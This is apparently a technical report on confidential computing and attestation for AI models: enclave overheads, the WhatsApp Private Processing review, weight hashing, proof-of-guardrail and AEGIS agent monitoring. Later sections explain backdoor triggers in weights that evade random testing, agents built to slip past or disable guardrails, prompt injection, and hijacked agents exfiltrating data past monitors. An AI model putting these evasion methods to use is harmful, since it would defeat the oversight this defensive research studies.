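If an accelerator has built-in protection, the simplest design gives the decryption key only to the accelerator. The main processor passes along encrypted data that it cannot read, so it needs no enclave. Alternatively, an enclave on the processor decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator. Nvidia's system uses the second design, so a Hopper GPU cannot form a protected group in a server whose processor lacks TDX or AMD's equivalent.

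An accelerator without such features can only be attached to the processor's enclave. The hardware stops programs outside the enclave from using it, but the data travel to it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this approach is not "airtight" and needs other safeguards, such as isolation within the accelerator and disabled debugging tools. The verifier also gets less evidence, because an accelerator that cannot sign a report cannot prove its identity or firmware version. The verifier has to rely on what the software in the enclave reports about it.

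The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and excludes the links between accelerators, so its design needs additions before it can cover a trillion-parameter model. The paper also suggests a general-purpose loading program that can run many models, which avoids the need for a new enclave program for each one. However, the program's measurement then does not identify the model, so a verifier would also need a measurement of the weights, or proof that the key server released the key only to one particular model.

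Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account could change the key server's rules for releasing the key and then decrypt the weights elsewhere. A key server that runs inside the enclave removes this risk but is harder to build.

With suitable chips, machines at customers' sites can use the same protection as those in a data centre. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies the same key-release process to models on a customer's own servers. A single RTX Pro 6000 has 96 GB of memory, so at 8 bits per parameter it can hold a model of somewhat under 96 billion parameters. The customer has physical access to the machine, which makes some attacks easier.

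Ansari thinks Arm's newer enclave design could be useful for monitoring models in use on phones and other small devices. But Ansari cautions that security in data centres may not carry over to such devices, because researchers keep finding flaws in enclaves built on TrustZone, Arm's older technology.

### How quickly support can spread

Operators cannot add a fused signing key to an old chip with a software update. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that a new on-chip mechanism for counting computation would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Protected eight-GPU Blackwell groups already exist, so only the adoption period applies to them. If adoption takes four years, they would be widespread in 2029, counting from August 2025, and the Vera Rubin rack would be widespread in 2030, counting from 2026. These dates are rough because the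 estimate was for a different feature.

Rapid growth in computing capacity could shorten the wait. If total capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, every new chip supports attestation and no old chip retires, the capable share after *t* years is:

capable share = 1 − 1 ÷ gᵗ

If capacity doubles every year and all the old chips keep running, new chips make up 94% of the total after four years. At 30% growth a year, they make up only 65%. The old chips don't affect an app's users if their own service runs on new ones, but a treaty inspector has to account for both. Baker and colleagues write that insecure chips may need replacing before verification can rely on built-in features. They propose external monitoring devices as an alternative, because operators could add some versions to existing machines.

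## What protected running costs in speed and money

Cost affects whether operators turn on enclave protection on chips that support it. A protected machine does the same work more slowly, so the operator needs more machines to serve the same users, and engineers have to adapt the software. Published slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than fortyfold, mainly because the tests differ in task and software, and the highest figures come from an emulation.

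Most of the tests measure *throughput*, the number of tokens a machine produces per second for all its users together.

### Where the time goes

Protection hardly slows computation inside the GPU. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, at 99.8% of its unprotected speed. The delays come from encrypting the data and commands that enter or leave the GPU.

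Transfers between the processor and the GPU slow down the most. In the same tests, protection cut the speed at which a single program could send data to the GPU to about 11 GB per second, a fifth of the usual rate. Each transfer also took about 330 microseconds (millionths of a second) to set up, however small it was. Roughly:

transfer time = number of transfers × set-up time + total data ÷ speed

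At these rates, sending 1 GB takes about 0.09 seconds in one piece and about 3.4 seconds in 10,000 pieces, nearly all of which is set-up. Ordinary AI software sends many small pieces because an unprotected machine can overlap them with one another and with the GPU's calculations. Under protection, a program's transfers have to queue, and the program waits for each to finish.

The processor also has to tell the GPU to start each calculation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* puts the delay added by protection at about 12 microseconds per command on a B200. A model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 commands per step to produce one token for each of eight requests. Protection therefore added about 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds) to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third.

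This delay is the same for each step however many requests the step handles, so it adds proportionally less time when a large batch makes the step longer. If a batch were large enough for a step to take 45 milliseconds, the 2.2-millisecond delay would add only 5%. Software can also reduce the delay by recording a fixed sequence of commands and sending it to the GPU as one. In a test program with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the commands singly, and 1.04 times as long when it sent the recorded sequence.

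Batching does less to reduce the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs, because more requests mean more data to exchange. On B200s this encryption cut NVLink bandwidth by 11 to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The slowdown is greatest when the GPUs have to combine their results at every layer of the model.

The two studies differ on which delay matters most on a single GPU. The B200 tests attribute it to the commands. Yin and Wang rule out the commands in their own case and trace 1.54 of the 1.56 lost seconds to 1,138 small transfers. They ran a larger model with far more simultaneous requests, so each explanation may be right for its own set-up. In both cases, the remedy is to cross the GPU's boundary less often.

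### Losses when a model answers users

In July 2026 Nvidia claimed that protected inference (running a trained model) reaches up to 98% of unprotected performance on Blackwell. In its benchmark on B300 GPUs, Nvidia tested 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%, so 98% is close to the best case. For the shorter prompts, the loss grew from 2.0% at four simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128, which is consistent with the model's GPUs exchanging more data as the load rises. Nvidia also used modified versions of the software that serves the model.

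Those modifications matter a great deal. In the B200 tests, an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU lost 34 to 39% of its throughput with unmodified software, because protection made the GPU wait while the server read back each finished token. Normally the GPU works on the next token during that read. With modified software, a different model on one GPU typically lost about 1% or less. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The B200 study's authors work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang's employer sells confidential computing, so neither study is disinterested.

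Researchers without a confidential-computing product to sell have tested the older H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), an ETH Zurich study with some support from Intel, found speed losses of 4 to 8% on a rented Azure machine. The losses shrank as batches and prompts grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from researchers at Anonym, a part of Mozilla, found larger losses on Google Cloud. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% for two models. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the protected speed, which gives the extra hardware an operator needs to make up the loss.

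| Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 397 billion parameters, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% | Nvidia |
| One B300 | 120 billion parameters, limited request rate | 1% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 | 26 billion parameters, heavy load, default settings | 28% | Yin and Wang |
| One H100 | 7 billion parameters, various batch sizes | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
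| One H100 | 7 billion parameters, 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | 30 billion parameters, 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |

The 1% result for the limited request rate is weak evidence of capacity, because a machine with time to spare can absorb delays. Newer hardware doesn't necessarily lose less speed. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, which finishes its calculations sooner but still waits for the transfers.

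### Short answers, sudden load and moving data

The slowdown is much smaller when the answer is long. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, eight B200s lost 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens and 1% when it wrote 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they read the prompt but little for each token they write afterwards, so the initial delay is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. A safety filter that reads a whole conversation and returns a single score would be slowed relatively heavily if it needed several GPUs.

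Longer prompts can increase or reduce the speed lost to protection. With 256-token answers, one model's loss rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Another model was divided so that its GPUs exchanged less data while reading the prompt, and its loss fell from 11% to 2%. Operators can therefore avoid much of this loss by choosing how to divide the model with protection in mind.

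Average losses also don't show what happens when many requests arrive at once. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the larger model's throughput stopped improving at 32 simultaneous requests with protection and at about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the protected machine and 2.9 seconds on the unprotected one. At 40 and 50 requests, when both machines were full, the waits differed by only about 10%. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 15 to 25% spare capacity, then testing with the operator's own traffic.

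Protection most slows services that move a lot of data in and out of the GPU. To free GPU memory, a service can store the intermediate results of a paused conversation in main memory and reload them when the user returns. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, protection raised the wait for the first token after such a reload from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Changing one setting to stop the software from attempting to overlap transfers cut the wait to 413 milliseconds. Loading a model with 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds with the standard program and 8 seconds with one written for protected GPUs. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the effects are too large for ordinary variation to explain.

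### Training across several GPUs

Training needs far more communication between GPUs than answering questions does. In the most common arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model and learns from different examples, and after each step the GPUs average their corrections. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted the encryption this requires. If *n* GPUs pass their corrections around a ring and make *k* such exchanges per training step, each GPU performs:

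encryptions and decryptions = 4 × k × (n − 1)

With four GPUs, protected training took 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-2 XL needed 142 exchanges per step, which meant 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations on each GPU. Bundling the corrections into fewer, larger packages cut GPT-2 XL's training time to about three times its unprotected time.

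These factors come from an emulation. Nvidia had not released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on ordinary GPUs. They checked their programs against a real protected H100, but using a single GPU meant they could not check the links between GPUs, which cause nearly all the slowdown in the study.

Blackwell has link encryption built in, and the measured slowdown is much smaller than in the emulation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that a model with 41 billion parameters on eight B200s took 13.95 seconds per training step without protection and 15.8 with it, an increase of 13%. Protection added 11% for a second model of similar size. It added 24% for the first model with 8-bit arithmetic, which speeds up the calculations but not the exchanges of data. The emulation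 is therefore a poor guide to training on one Blackwell server, though it shows what can happen when software has to do the encrypting.

Neither study measured training across many servers. Once protection is on, a GPU in the B200 system can no longer exchange data directly with the network card, so the data must pass through the processors at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between protected H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. A treaty inspector who wants a training run on thousands of GPUs attested should not assume it would lose only 13%.

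### Attestable Audits

A much higher cost estimate comes from an experiment in AI auditing. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a confidential evaluation that also lets users confirm later that they are talking to the tested model. It works as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation report. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
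2. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area from which the test program and the model cannot tamper with the rest of the enclave's software.
3. It signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, test program and questions to one overall result, and publishes the record in a transparency log.
4. When the model goes into service, another enclave compares the model's hash with the log before it accepts users' questions. It can sign each answer together with the audit result.

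The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, summarisation and its response to toxic prompts, using 500 prompts for each. Their prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which do not cover GPUs and which they chose as a lowest common denominator. To save memory, they compressed the model's parameters to 4 bits each, which made it less accurate. They compared the enclave with unprotected processors and with an Nvidia L40S GPU that ran the model at 16 bits.

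| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, no enclave | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference compares the *unprotected* four-core machine with the GPU ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, but most of that difference has little to do with protection. Using a CPU instead of a faster GPU accounts for a factor of almost 22. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the unprotected machine, mainly because the researchers had to rent an eight-core machine and could give the enclave only four of the cores. On the same number of cores, the enclave ran at 90% of the unprotected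 speed.

Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to have an overhead "as small as 5×", but they didn't measure this or specify whether it refers to time, money or both. Nvidia measured its 98% figure by comparing the same GPUs, model and number format with protection on and off. The closest equivalent in the audit experiment is the 90% that the enclave retained on four cores, which is much nearer to Nvidia's figure than a fivefold slowdown would be. The later H100 measurements also suggest that a factor of five is pessimistic for a model that fits on one GPU.

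For a single audit, even the prototype's cost is small. A test that needs a million tokens would cost $58 in the enclave and $1.20 on the GPU. Time is a bigger problem, because the test would take more than six days in the enclave and under an hour and a half on the GPU. Compression also weakens the result. The design lets a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. But the two can behave differently, as their scores of 51.4% and 58.9% suggest, so the record doesn't prove that the full model would have passed.

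Processor-only inference can also be much cheaper than this. Chrapek and colleagues used 60-core Intel processors with built-in matrix arithmetic units and software written to use them. For a model with 7 billion parameters and few requests at a time, a protected H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the protected processor, but the costs became equal at a batch of 128. An organisation that runs a small model occasionally may therefore not need a protected GPU.

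### From lost speed to money

Let *r* be the share of throughput that a system retains under protection. If it normally costs *C* to run, the operator needs 1/*r* times as much machine time for the same work, so:

added cost = C × (1/r − 1) + F

*F* is the fixed cost of the engineering. Leaving *F* out for the moment, these are the extra costs on a running bill of $10 million:

| Case | Retained throughput | Added running cost |
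|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's claim for Blackwell inference | 0.98 | $204,000 |
| Worst result in Nvidia's benchmark | 0.925 | $0.8 million |
| Training on eight B200s, 13% longer | 0.88 | $1.3 million |
| 30-billion-parameter model on one H100 | 0.825 | $2.1 million |
| Unmodified software on one B200, worst result | 0.61 | $6.4 million |
| A fivefold overhead | 0.2 | $40 million |

A company with idle machines would pay less than this because it could use them to make up the loss, while a company that promises quick answers at busy times might pay more.

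The formula also assumes that a protected machine costs the same per hour as an ordinary one. In the audit experiment, Amazon's eight-core machine cost $0.38 an hour with or without an enclave, although the enclave could use only half of the machine. Azure offers its protected and ordinary H100 machines as separate products, so it can price them differently. If protected machines cost a fraction *p* more, the first part of the formula becomes C × ((1 + p)/r − 1). With an invented surcharge of 10% and *r* = 0.98, the added running cost rises from $204,000 to $1.2 million. For well-adapted software, a modest surcharge can therefore add more to the running cost than the slowdown does.

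### Engineering effort and small systems

Public evidence on *F* consists mostly of engineers' descriptions of what went wrong. Getting software to run is easier than getting it to run well. Chrapek and colleagues report that existing GPU programs need no changes for Nvidia's protected mode. But Intel's drivers did not follow the researchers' instructions about where to place data in memory, and on a server with two processors the slowdown under SGX reached 230%. Schnabl and colleagues complain of limited documentation and a lack of easy-to-use software libraries.

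Protection also disables some of the tools engineers use to find such problems, because detailed timings could leak secrets. In the B200 tests, leftover state from an earlier run made a workload appear to lose 16% when the real loss was 2%. Yin and Wang tried several plausible repairs that barely helped before they traced the problem to the scheduling setting. A company without specialists might accept a 30% loss or turn the protection off. None of these accounts includes a cost in staff hours or salaries, so any value for *F* is a guess.

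Suppose adapting one system costs $500,000. For a single service with a $10 million bill and *r* = 0.98, the total added cost is $704,000, or 7%. If the same $10 million bill is instead split evenly among 100 different systems, the slowdown still costs $204,000, but the engineering costs 100 × $500,000 = $50 million. Each owner would pay $502,000 to protect a system that costs $100,000 to run, and faster hardware could save at most $2,000 of that.

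Engineering and lost speed cost the same when C = F ÷ (1/r − 1). With these figures, that is a running bill of $24.5 million, and below it engineering costs more. If the 100 owners shared a platform that cost $2 million to build, and each spent $20,000 to move to it, the engineering would cost $4 million in total. Organisations could share a platform this way if they can all run their models on the same serving software. A hospital whose diagnostic model is built into a scanner, or a utility with its own control program, would probably still have to pay for most of the work itself.

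## What a software measurement leaves out

An operator that has bought protected machines still has to decide what to measure. Careful engineering can close most of the gaps left by unmeasured settings. But even when the measurement is complete and the model is correctly identified, the model can be dangerous, dishonest or trained to react to a secret phrase.

### The review of WhatsApp's Private Processing

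Gloria Z argues that the launch measurement must cover every component that influences how the model runs, including feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments. The example of an operator quietly raising a filter threshold to 0.99 was invented, but reviewers found the same kind of gap in WhatsApp's service before it launched.

Meta hired Trail of Bits to review WhatsApp's Private Processing, and six consultants worked on the review in February 2025 with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes 28 issues. Eight were of high severity, and two of those involved unmeasured inputs.

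One of these concerned a disk image of configuration files and certificates that the host computer gives each confidential virtual machine as it starts. One file on the disk set environment variables for a start-up program, and Linux has a variable that makes a program load extra code. An engineer with access to the host could have set that variable and supplied malicious code, which would have run with full administrator rights inside the enclave. The user's app would still have received a valid report with the expected measurement.

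The other unmeasured input was the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs. The reviewers added a table for a nonexistent device, with a set-up routine that wrote a value to an address they chose in the enclave's memory. AMD's launch measurement stayed the same because it does not cover these tables.

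Meta fixed the two problems differently. The start-up disk is still unmeasured, but the virtual machine now accepts only a fixed set of environment variables, with short values made of harmless characters. For the hardware tables, Meta added the hash of the expected table to the launch measurement, and a new bootloader checks the table it receives against that hash. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws the general rule that enclave software should treat all unmeasured data as potentially hostile. Measuring an input is safer than filtering it, but every legitimate change then needs a new reference value. Filtering avoids that work, but somebody has to confirm that the filter is strict enough.

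These are the findings that bear most on what a report proves:

| Problem | Severity | Possible result | Status after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured environment variables | high | the host runs its own code in the enclave | resolved |
| Unmeasured hardware tables | high | the host writes to the enclave's memory | resolved |
| No fresh number from the app in the report | high | an attacker reuses a report from a compromised enclave | resolved |
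| No check of the GPUs' reports | high | the enclave sends data to an unverified GPU | resolved |
| Builds that outsiders cannot reproduce | high | one engineer hides a change in the software | partly resolved |
| Service starts after a failed check of the weights | low | the service uses unapproved weights or prompts | resolved |
| File names missing from the hash of the weights | low | files swap roles without changing the hash | unresolved |

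Meta resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four and left eight open. Trail of Bits wrote in 2026 that Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, because Meta had only partly resolved two high-severity issues, one with the builds and one with proving that the processors are Meta's own. The summary of the 2025 review also counts the file-name problem as resolved, but the detailed fix review, which is more likely to be right, lists it as unresolved and includes Meta's reasons for leaving it.

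Trail of Bits expects other enclave services to have similar flaws. Meta's service looks worse than its competitors' partly because Meta allowed the findings to be published.

### Programs that fail or change after start-up

The measurement shows that the enclave loaded a program, but the program may still fail to do its job. WhatsApp's enclaves ran a program that checked the model's weights and prompts against a transparency log. When Hess and colleagues altered one of the files, this program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. The measurement was still correct, because it identified software that contained the check and ignored its result. Meta fixed the start-up order, and a test confirmed that the service no longer starts if the check fails.

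Developers can make it harder for an attacker to change the software after launch by leaving out everything the service does not need. Gloria Z lists the command line, remote login and the package manager, which installs new software.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) takes a different approach to later changes. In this system, built at Nokia Bell Labs, a small SGX enclave is the only administrator of a larger confidential virtual machine. The enclave's public source code defines the administrative actions it can perform, so a verifier who checks the enclave's measurement knows how it can alter the virtual machine. The operator can start and stop the machine and install the service through the enclave, but cannot log in and make other changes. The system does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel.

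### Binding the weights to the report

Model weights are usually too large for the memory that the processor measures at launch. The processor instead measures a loading program, which hashes the weights when they arrive. The loader then compares the result with an approved hash or adds it to one of the registers. The verifier therefore relies on the hardware to identify the loader and on the loader to identify the model.

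WhatsApp's enclaves compare hashes of weights and prompts with entries in a log that Cloudflare monitors. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a second security review, also describes hashes of prompts in this log. The public can see that Meta has registered a new model or prompt, but only reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can examine the files.

The unresolved file-name problem concerns how Meta computes these hashes. For a folder with two files, the rule is:

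folder hash = SHA256(SHA256(file 1) ‖ SHA256(file 2))

The files are in alphabetical order of their names, but the names themselves do not enter the hash. Hess and colleagues give an example with two prompts for summarising conversations:

| | Published folder | Rearranged folder |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 | summarize_long_conversations: long prompt | ignored: long prompt |
| File 2 | summarize_short_conversations: short prompt | summarize_long_conversations: short prompt |
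| Folder hash | SHA256(SHA256(long prompt) ‖ SHA256(short prompt)) | the same |
| Prompt used for long conversations | long prompt | short prompt |

Swapping a summary prompt does little harm, but a folder could also contain an approved model and an older, unsafe one that the service appears not to use. If the operator renamed the files, the unsafe model could answer users under the approved hash. Meta replied that files of this type cannot run code in the enclave. That addresses the reviewers' concern that a disguised file could take control of the enclave, but swapping two models does not require either file to run code. The operator's options are limited because the reviewers would have to be shown both models beforehand. Including the file names in the hash would prevent the swap.

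Similar ambiguities can arise within a single file. Gloria Z warns that a hashing scheme may not specify the sequence of the values, perhaps because the developer wants to hide the model's architecture. Suppose a scheme hashes the four numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 but not their arrangement. One loader fills a 2 × 2 table row by row, and another fills it column by column:

row by row: (1 2 / 3 4), column by column: (1 3 / 2 4)

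Multiplying the first table by the input (1, 0) gives (1, 3), and multiplying the second by the same input gives (1, 2). The two models calculate different things, but the hash of their numbers is the same. Real models have billions of numbers, and most rearrangements would produce nonsense, but a developer who designed the model and the loader together could make both arrangements work.

Operators often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory. If the loader checks the hash before rounding, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions both pass as the original. The test scores in *Attestable Audits* suggested that the difference can matter. The operator can include the rounding method and its settings in the measurement, or hash the weights again after the last change. The second hash identifies the weights that run, but each compressed version then needs its own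 reference value and, ideally, its own tests.

### The chain from source code to behaviour

Suppose the measurement now covers every relevant file and setting. An auditor who wants to know how the service behaves still has to connect the hash to things that people can examine. For an ordinary program with a model inside, the work has five steps:

1. Obtain source code that people can read.
2. Compile it in a *reproducible build*, which produces exactly the same binary for everyone who repeats it.
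3. Compute the measurement of that binary and compare it with the enclave's report.
4. Review the source code for errors and hidden functions.
5. Test the model whose hash appears in the report, with the same prompts and settings.

Reproducible builds are difficult because a compiler may write the date or a folder name into the binary, and a different version of any library changes the result. Gloria Z explains that builds normally differ in small ways and that developers have to pin every tool and library by its hash. A common substitute is to let a service such as GitHub Actions compile the code and sign a statement about where the binary came from, but the auditor then has to trust that service.

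The WhatsApp review shows why the build process matters. At the time, engineers compiled the bootloader by hand and fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues describe how one engineer could have replaced it with a version that checks only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. Matching 4 bytes takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts on average, which is practical on ordinary computers, whereas matching all 32 would take about 2²⁵⁶. The altered bootloader would have passed all normal tests, and Meta would have published its measurement in the log as a legitimate release.

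Meta has since automated its builds and keeps a record of every component, which makes it harder for one engineer to deceive the rest of the company. Outsiders still cannot recreate the whole virtual machine from public source code, so they have to trust Meta about some of what the machine contains.

Secrecy affects each step differently:

| Step | If the code is secret | If the weights are secret |
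|---|---|---|
| Read the source | only selected reviewers can | not affected |
| Reproduce the build | outsiders cannot | not affected if the build excludes the weights |
| Compare the measurement | possible, but the operator supplies the reference value | possible, but the operator supplies the hash |
| Review | outsiders must work from compiled programs or trust a reviewer | outsiders cannot inspect the model |
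| Test | possible through the service | possible through the service or inside an enclave |

Akkus and Rimac propose a partial remedy for secret source code. An enclave compiles the code and signs a record that this source, identified only by its hash, produced this binary. They tested the idea on public software, and the process took 59 minutes for a version of the Linux kernel for the Raspberry Pi, a small computer. With such a record, the verifier no longer has to rely on the operator's promise about the build, but somebody the verifier trusts would still have to read the source code to find out what it does.

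Publishing the weights helps less than publishing the source code, because a reviewer cannot read weights the way they read code. A model may answer normally until a particular phrase appears. Hess and colleagues describe how Meta's engineers could use this in WhatsApp, by training a model to write unusually long answers whenever a message contained certain keywords. Encryption would hide the text but not its length, so someone watching the network could tell which requests contained the keywords. The enclave would still be working as designed, and the weights would match the log. Meta considers the risk low and has left the issue open.

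Random testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. If a share *p* of test prompts would set it off, the chance that *n* independent prompts all miss it is:

chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one prompt per million, a test of 10,000 prompts misses it 99% of the time. A test of a million prompts still misses it 37% of the time, and a developer who wants to avoid detection can choose a trigger phrase that no ordinary prompt contains.

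### Proving that a guardrail ran

Some developers try to control a model's behaviour with a *guardrail*, a separate filter that checks its answers or actions. A user of someone else's AI agent normally has no way to confirm that the promised guardrail is there. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, designed a way to prove it without revealing how the agent works:

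1. The developer puts a public guardrail into a public wrapper program, and the enclave measures both as it starts.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The measurement does not cover the agent.
3. The wrapper passes each user's message to the agent and applies the guardrail to its answer and, where relevant, to its use of tools.
4. The enclave signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the message and the answer.
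5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the public code, and confirms that the hash matches the answer they received.

The researchers tried this with OpenClaw on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with one guardrail for unsafe content and another that checks facts through web searches. They then altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the answer 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should. These tests show that the signature and hashes work, but none involved an attacker trying to defeat the guardrail itself.

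The enclave made each part of the process slower:

| Task | Without enclave | With enclave | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for unsafe content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answer in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Check of facts | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answer in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5. Jin and colleagues give an average added delay of 34%, but the four percentages in the table average only 30%. The higher figure fits if one counts the whole process, including the signature, which gives an added delay of about 41% in the first test and 28% in the second. The times also varied a great deal between requests, partly because the system calls outside services, so the percentages are rough.

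For a chatbot, an extra second may be acceptable. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that can run OpenClaw without an enclave. That is about $140 a month instead of $7.60. Most of the difference comes from the size of the machine, because a Nitro enclave has to hold the whole guardrail program and its operating system in memory. These figures exclude what the developer pays for the language model, which could easily be the larger bill.

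The researchers say users should not treat proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Their content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. If an agent produced 1,000 unsafe answers of the same kind, about 460 would pass, each with a valid proof. Of the examples the filter flagged, 41% were safe. The fact checker missed 19% of false claims and rejected 39% of true ones.

A dishonest developer can study the guardrail's public code and deliberately design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to switch off the guardrail from inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing prompts but not programs in the private part, which would reduce this second risk. They also want researchers to agree on which guardrails count as good practice, since few users will judge the code themselves. A proof can then at least stop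 a developer from falsely claiming to run a respected guardrail.

### Agents that reach outside the enclave

The Proof-of-Guardrail prototype also shows how little of an agent an enclave may contain. The enclave contained the code that called the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard 3, the model that judged whether content was unsafe. Both models ran on outside servers. A verifier could confirm that the code sent each answer to the right company's address for checking, but not which model the company ran there. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust these services.

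Putting the models in attested enclaves would solve that part of the problem, but agents also read web pages, files and messages that affect their behaviour. An attacker can hide instructions in this material, a method known as *prompt injection*, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The enclave could hash and record everything the agent reads, but nobody can approve the contents in advance. An agent can therefore start leaking files even though its software has not changed.

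*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks an AI agent's actions while the agent runs. It is for computing clusters where many researchers share machines and storage. An agent there has its user's full permissions, so a hijacked agent can copy another project's data without breaking any access rule.

AEGIS starts with a written policy for each agent's task, which lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the agent's actions, and a collector on the machine signs a bundle of evidence every second. A central verifier compares the bundle with the policy and looks for suspicious links between agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent, block its access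 to storage, pause it, or stop it and cancel its credentials.

In tests on one machine, AEGIS detected four types of attack in all three trials of each. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds because the researchers started the attacks halfway through each one-second interval and AEGIS detected them when the interval ended. The delay was 5 seconds with a 10-second interval and 50 milliseconds with a 0.1-second interval. The test attacks sent out only 50 to 519 bytes before detection, but an attacker sending 100 MB per second could send out 50 MB in half a second.

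The quality of the policy matters at least as much as the interval. In a separate simulation, AEGIS caught all four attacks with its full set of rules. Removing any one of four special checks let one attack through, and a policy that restricted only file locations caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but that is far too few to predict how often it would interrupt real work. Li and colleagues accept that anything the policy does not forbid will not count as a violation, and they recommend that people review policies for sensitive work.

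Li and colleagues call this *behavioural attestation*, but no enclave signs the evidence. The system depends on the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler all being trustworthy. That is a reasonable assumption when a cluster's owner wants to catch hijacked agents, but an outside auditor checking the owner could not rely on it, because the owner controls all three. Running the kernel and collector in an attested enclave would let the auditor check which versions had loaded. Li and colleagues did not build this, and it would not help if an attacker took over the kernel later.

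### Signed test results for a particular model

An enclave can also produce evidence about behaviour by running a test and signing the result. Schnabl and colleagues' audit prototype does this for safety tests. Akkus and Rimac extend the method to other properties of models, datasets and programs. In their system, the owner uploads a secret model and a public test program. The test runs in a confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU and no network access, so it cannot send the model anywhere. The enclave that manages the process signs a certificate containing the hashes of the test program, the model and the output files. Anyone can check the certificate, even after the enclave has shut down.

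Earlier systems of this type, such as Laminator, ran in SGX enclaves without GPUs and could handle only small models and datasets. The largest language-model example in *CACTEE* used a model with only 135 million parameters, which took about an hour and five minutes to complete GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers did not run the same test without protection, so it is unclear how much of that time was due to the enclave. A model with a trillion parameters is more than 7,000 times as large and would need several GPUs, which their test machine did not have.

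A certificate of this kind is much more useful to an auditor than a matching hash alone, because it ties a score to a specific model. But the score covers only the test's questions. A good result on GPQA is no evidence about whether the model has hidden triggers, and a safety test with 500 prompts can miss a failure that another 500 would reveal.

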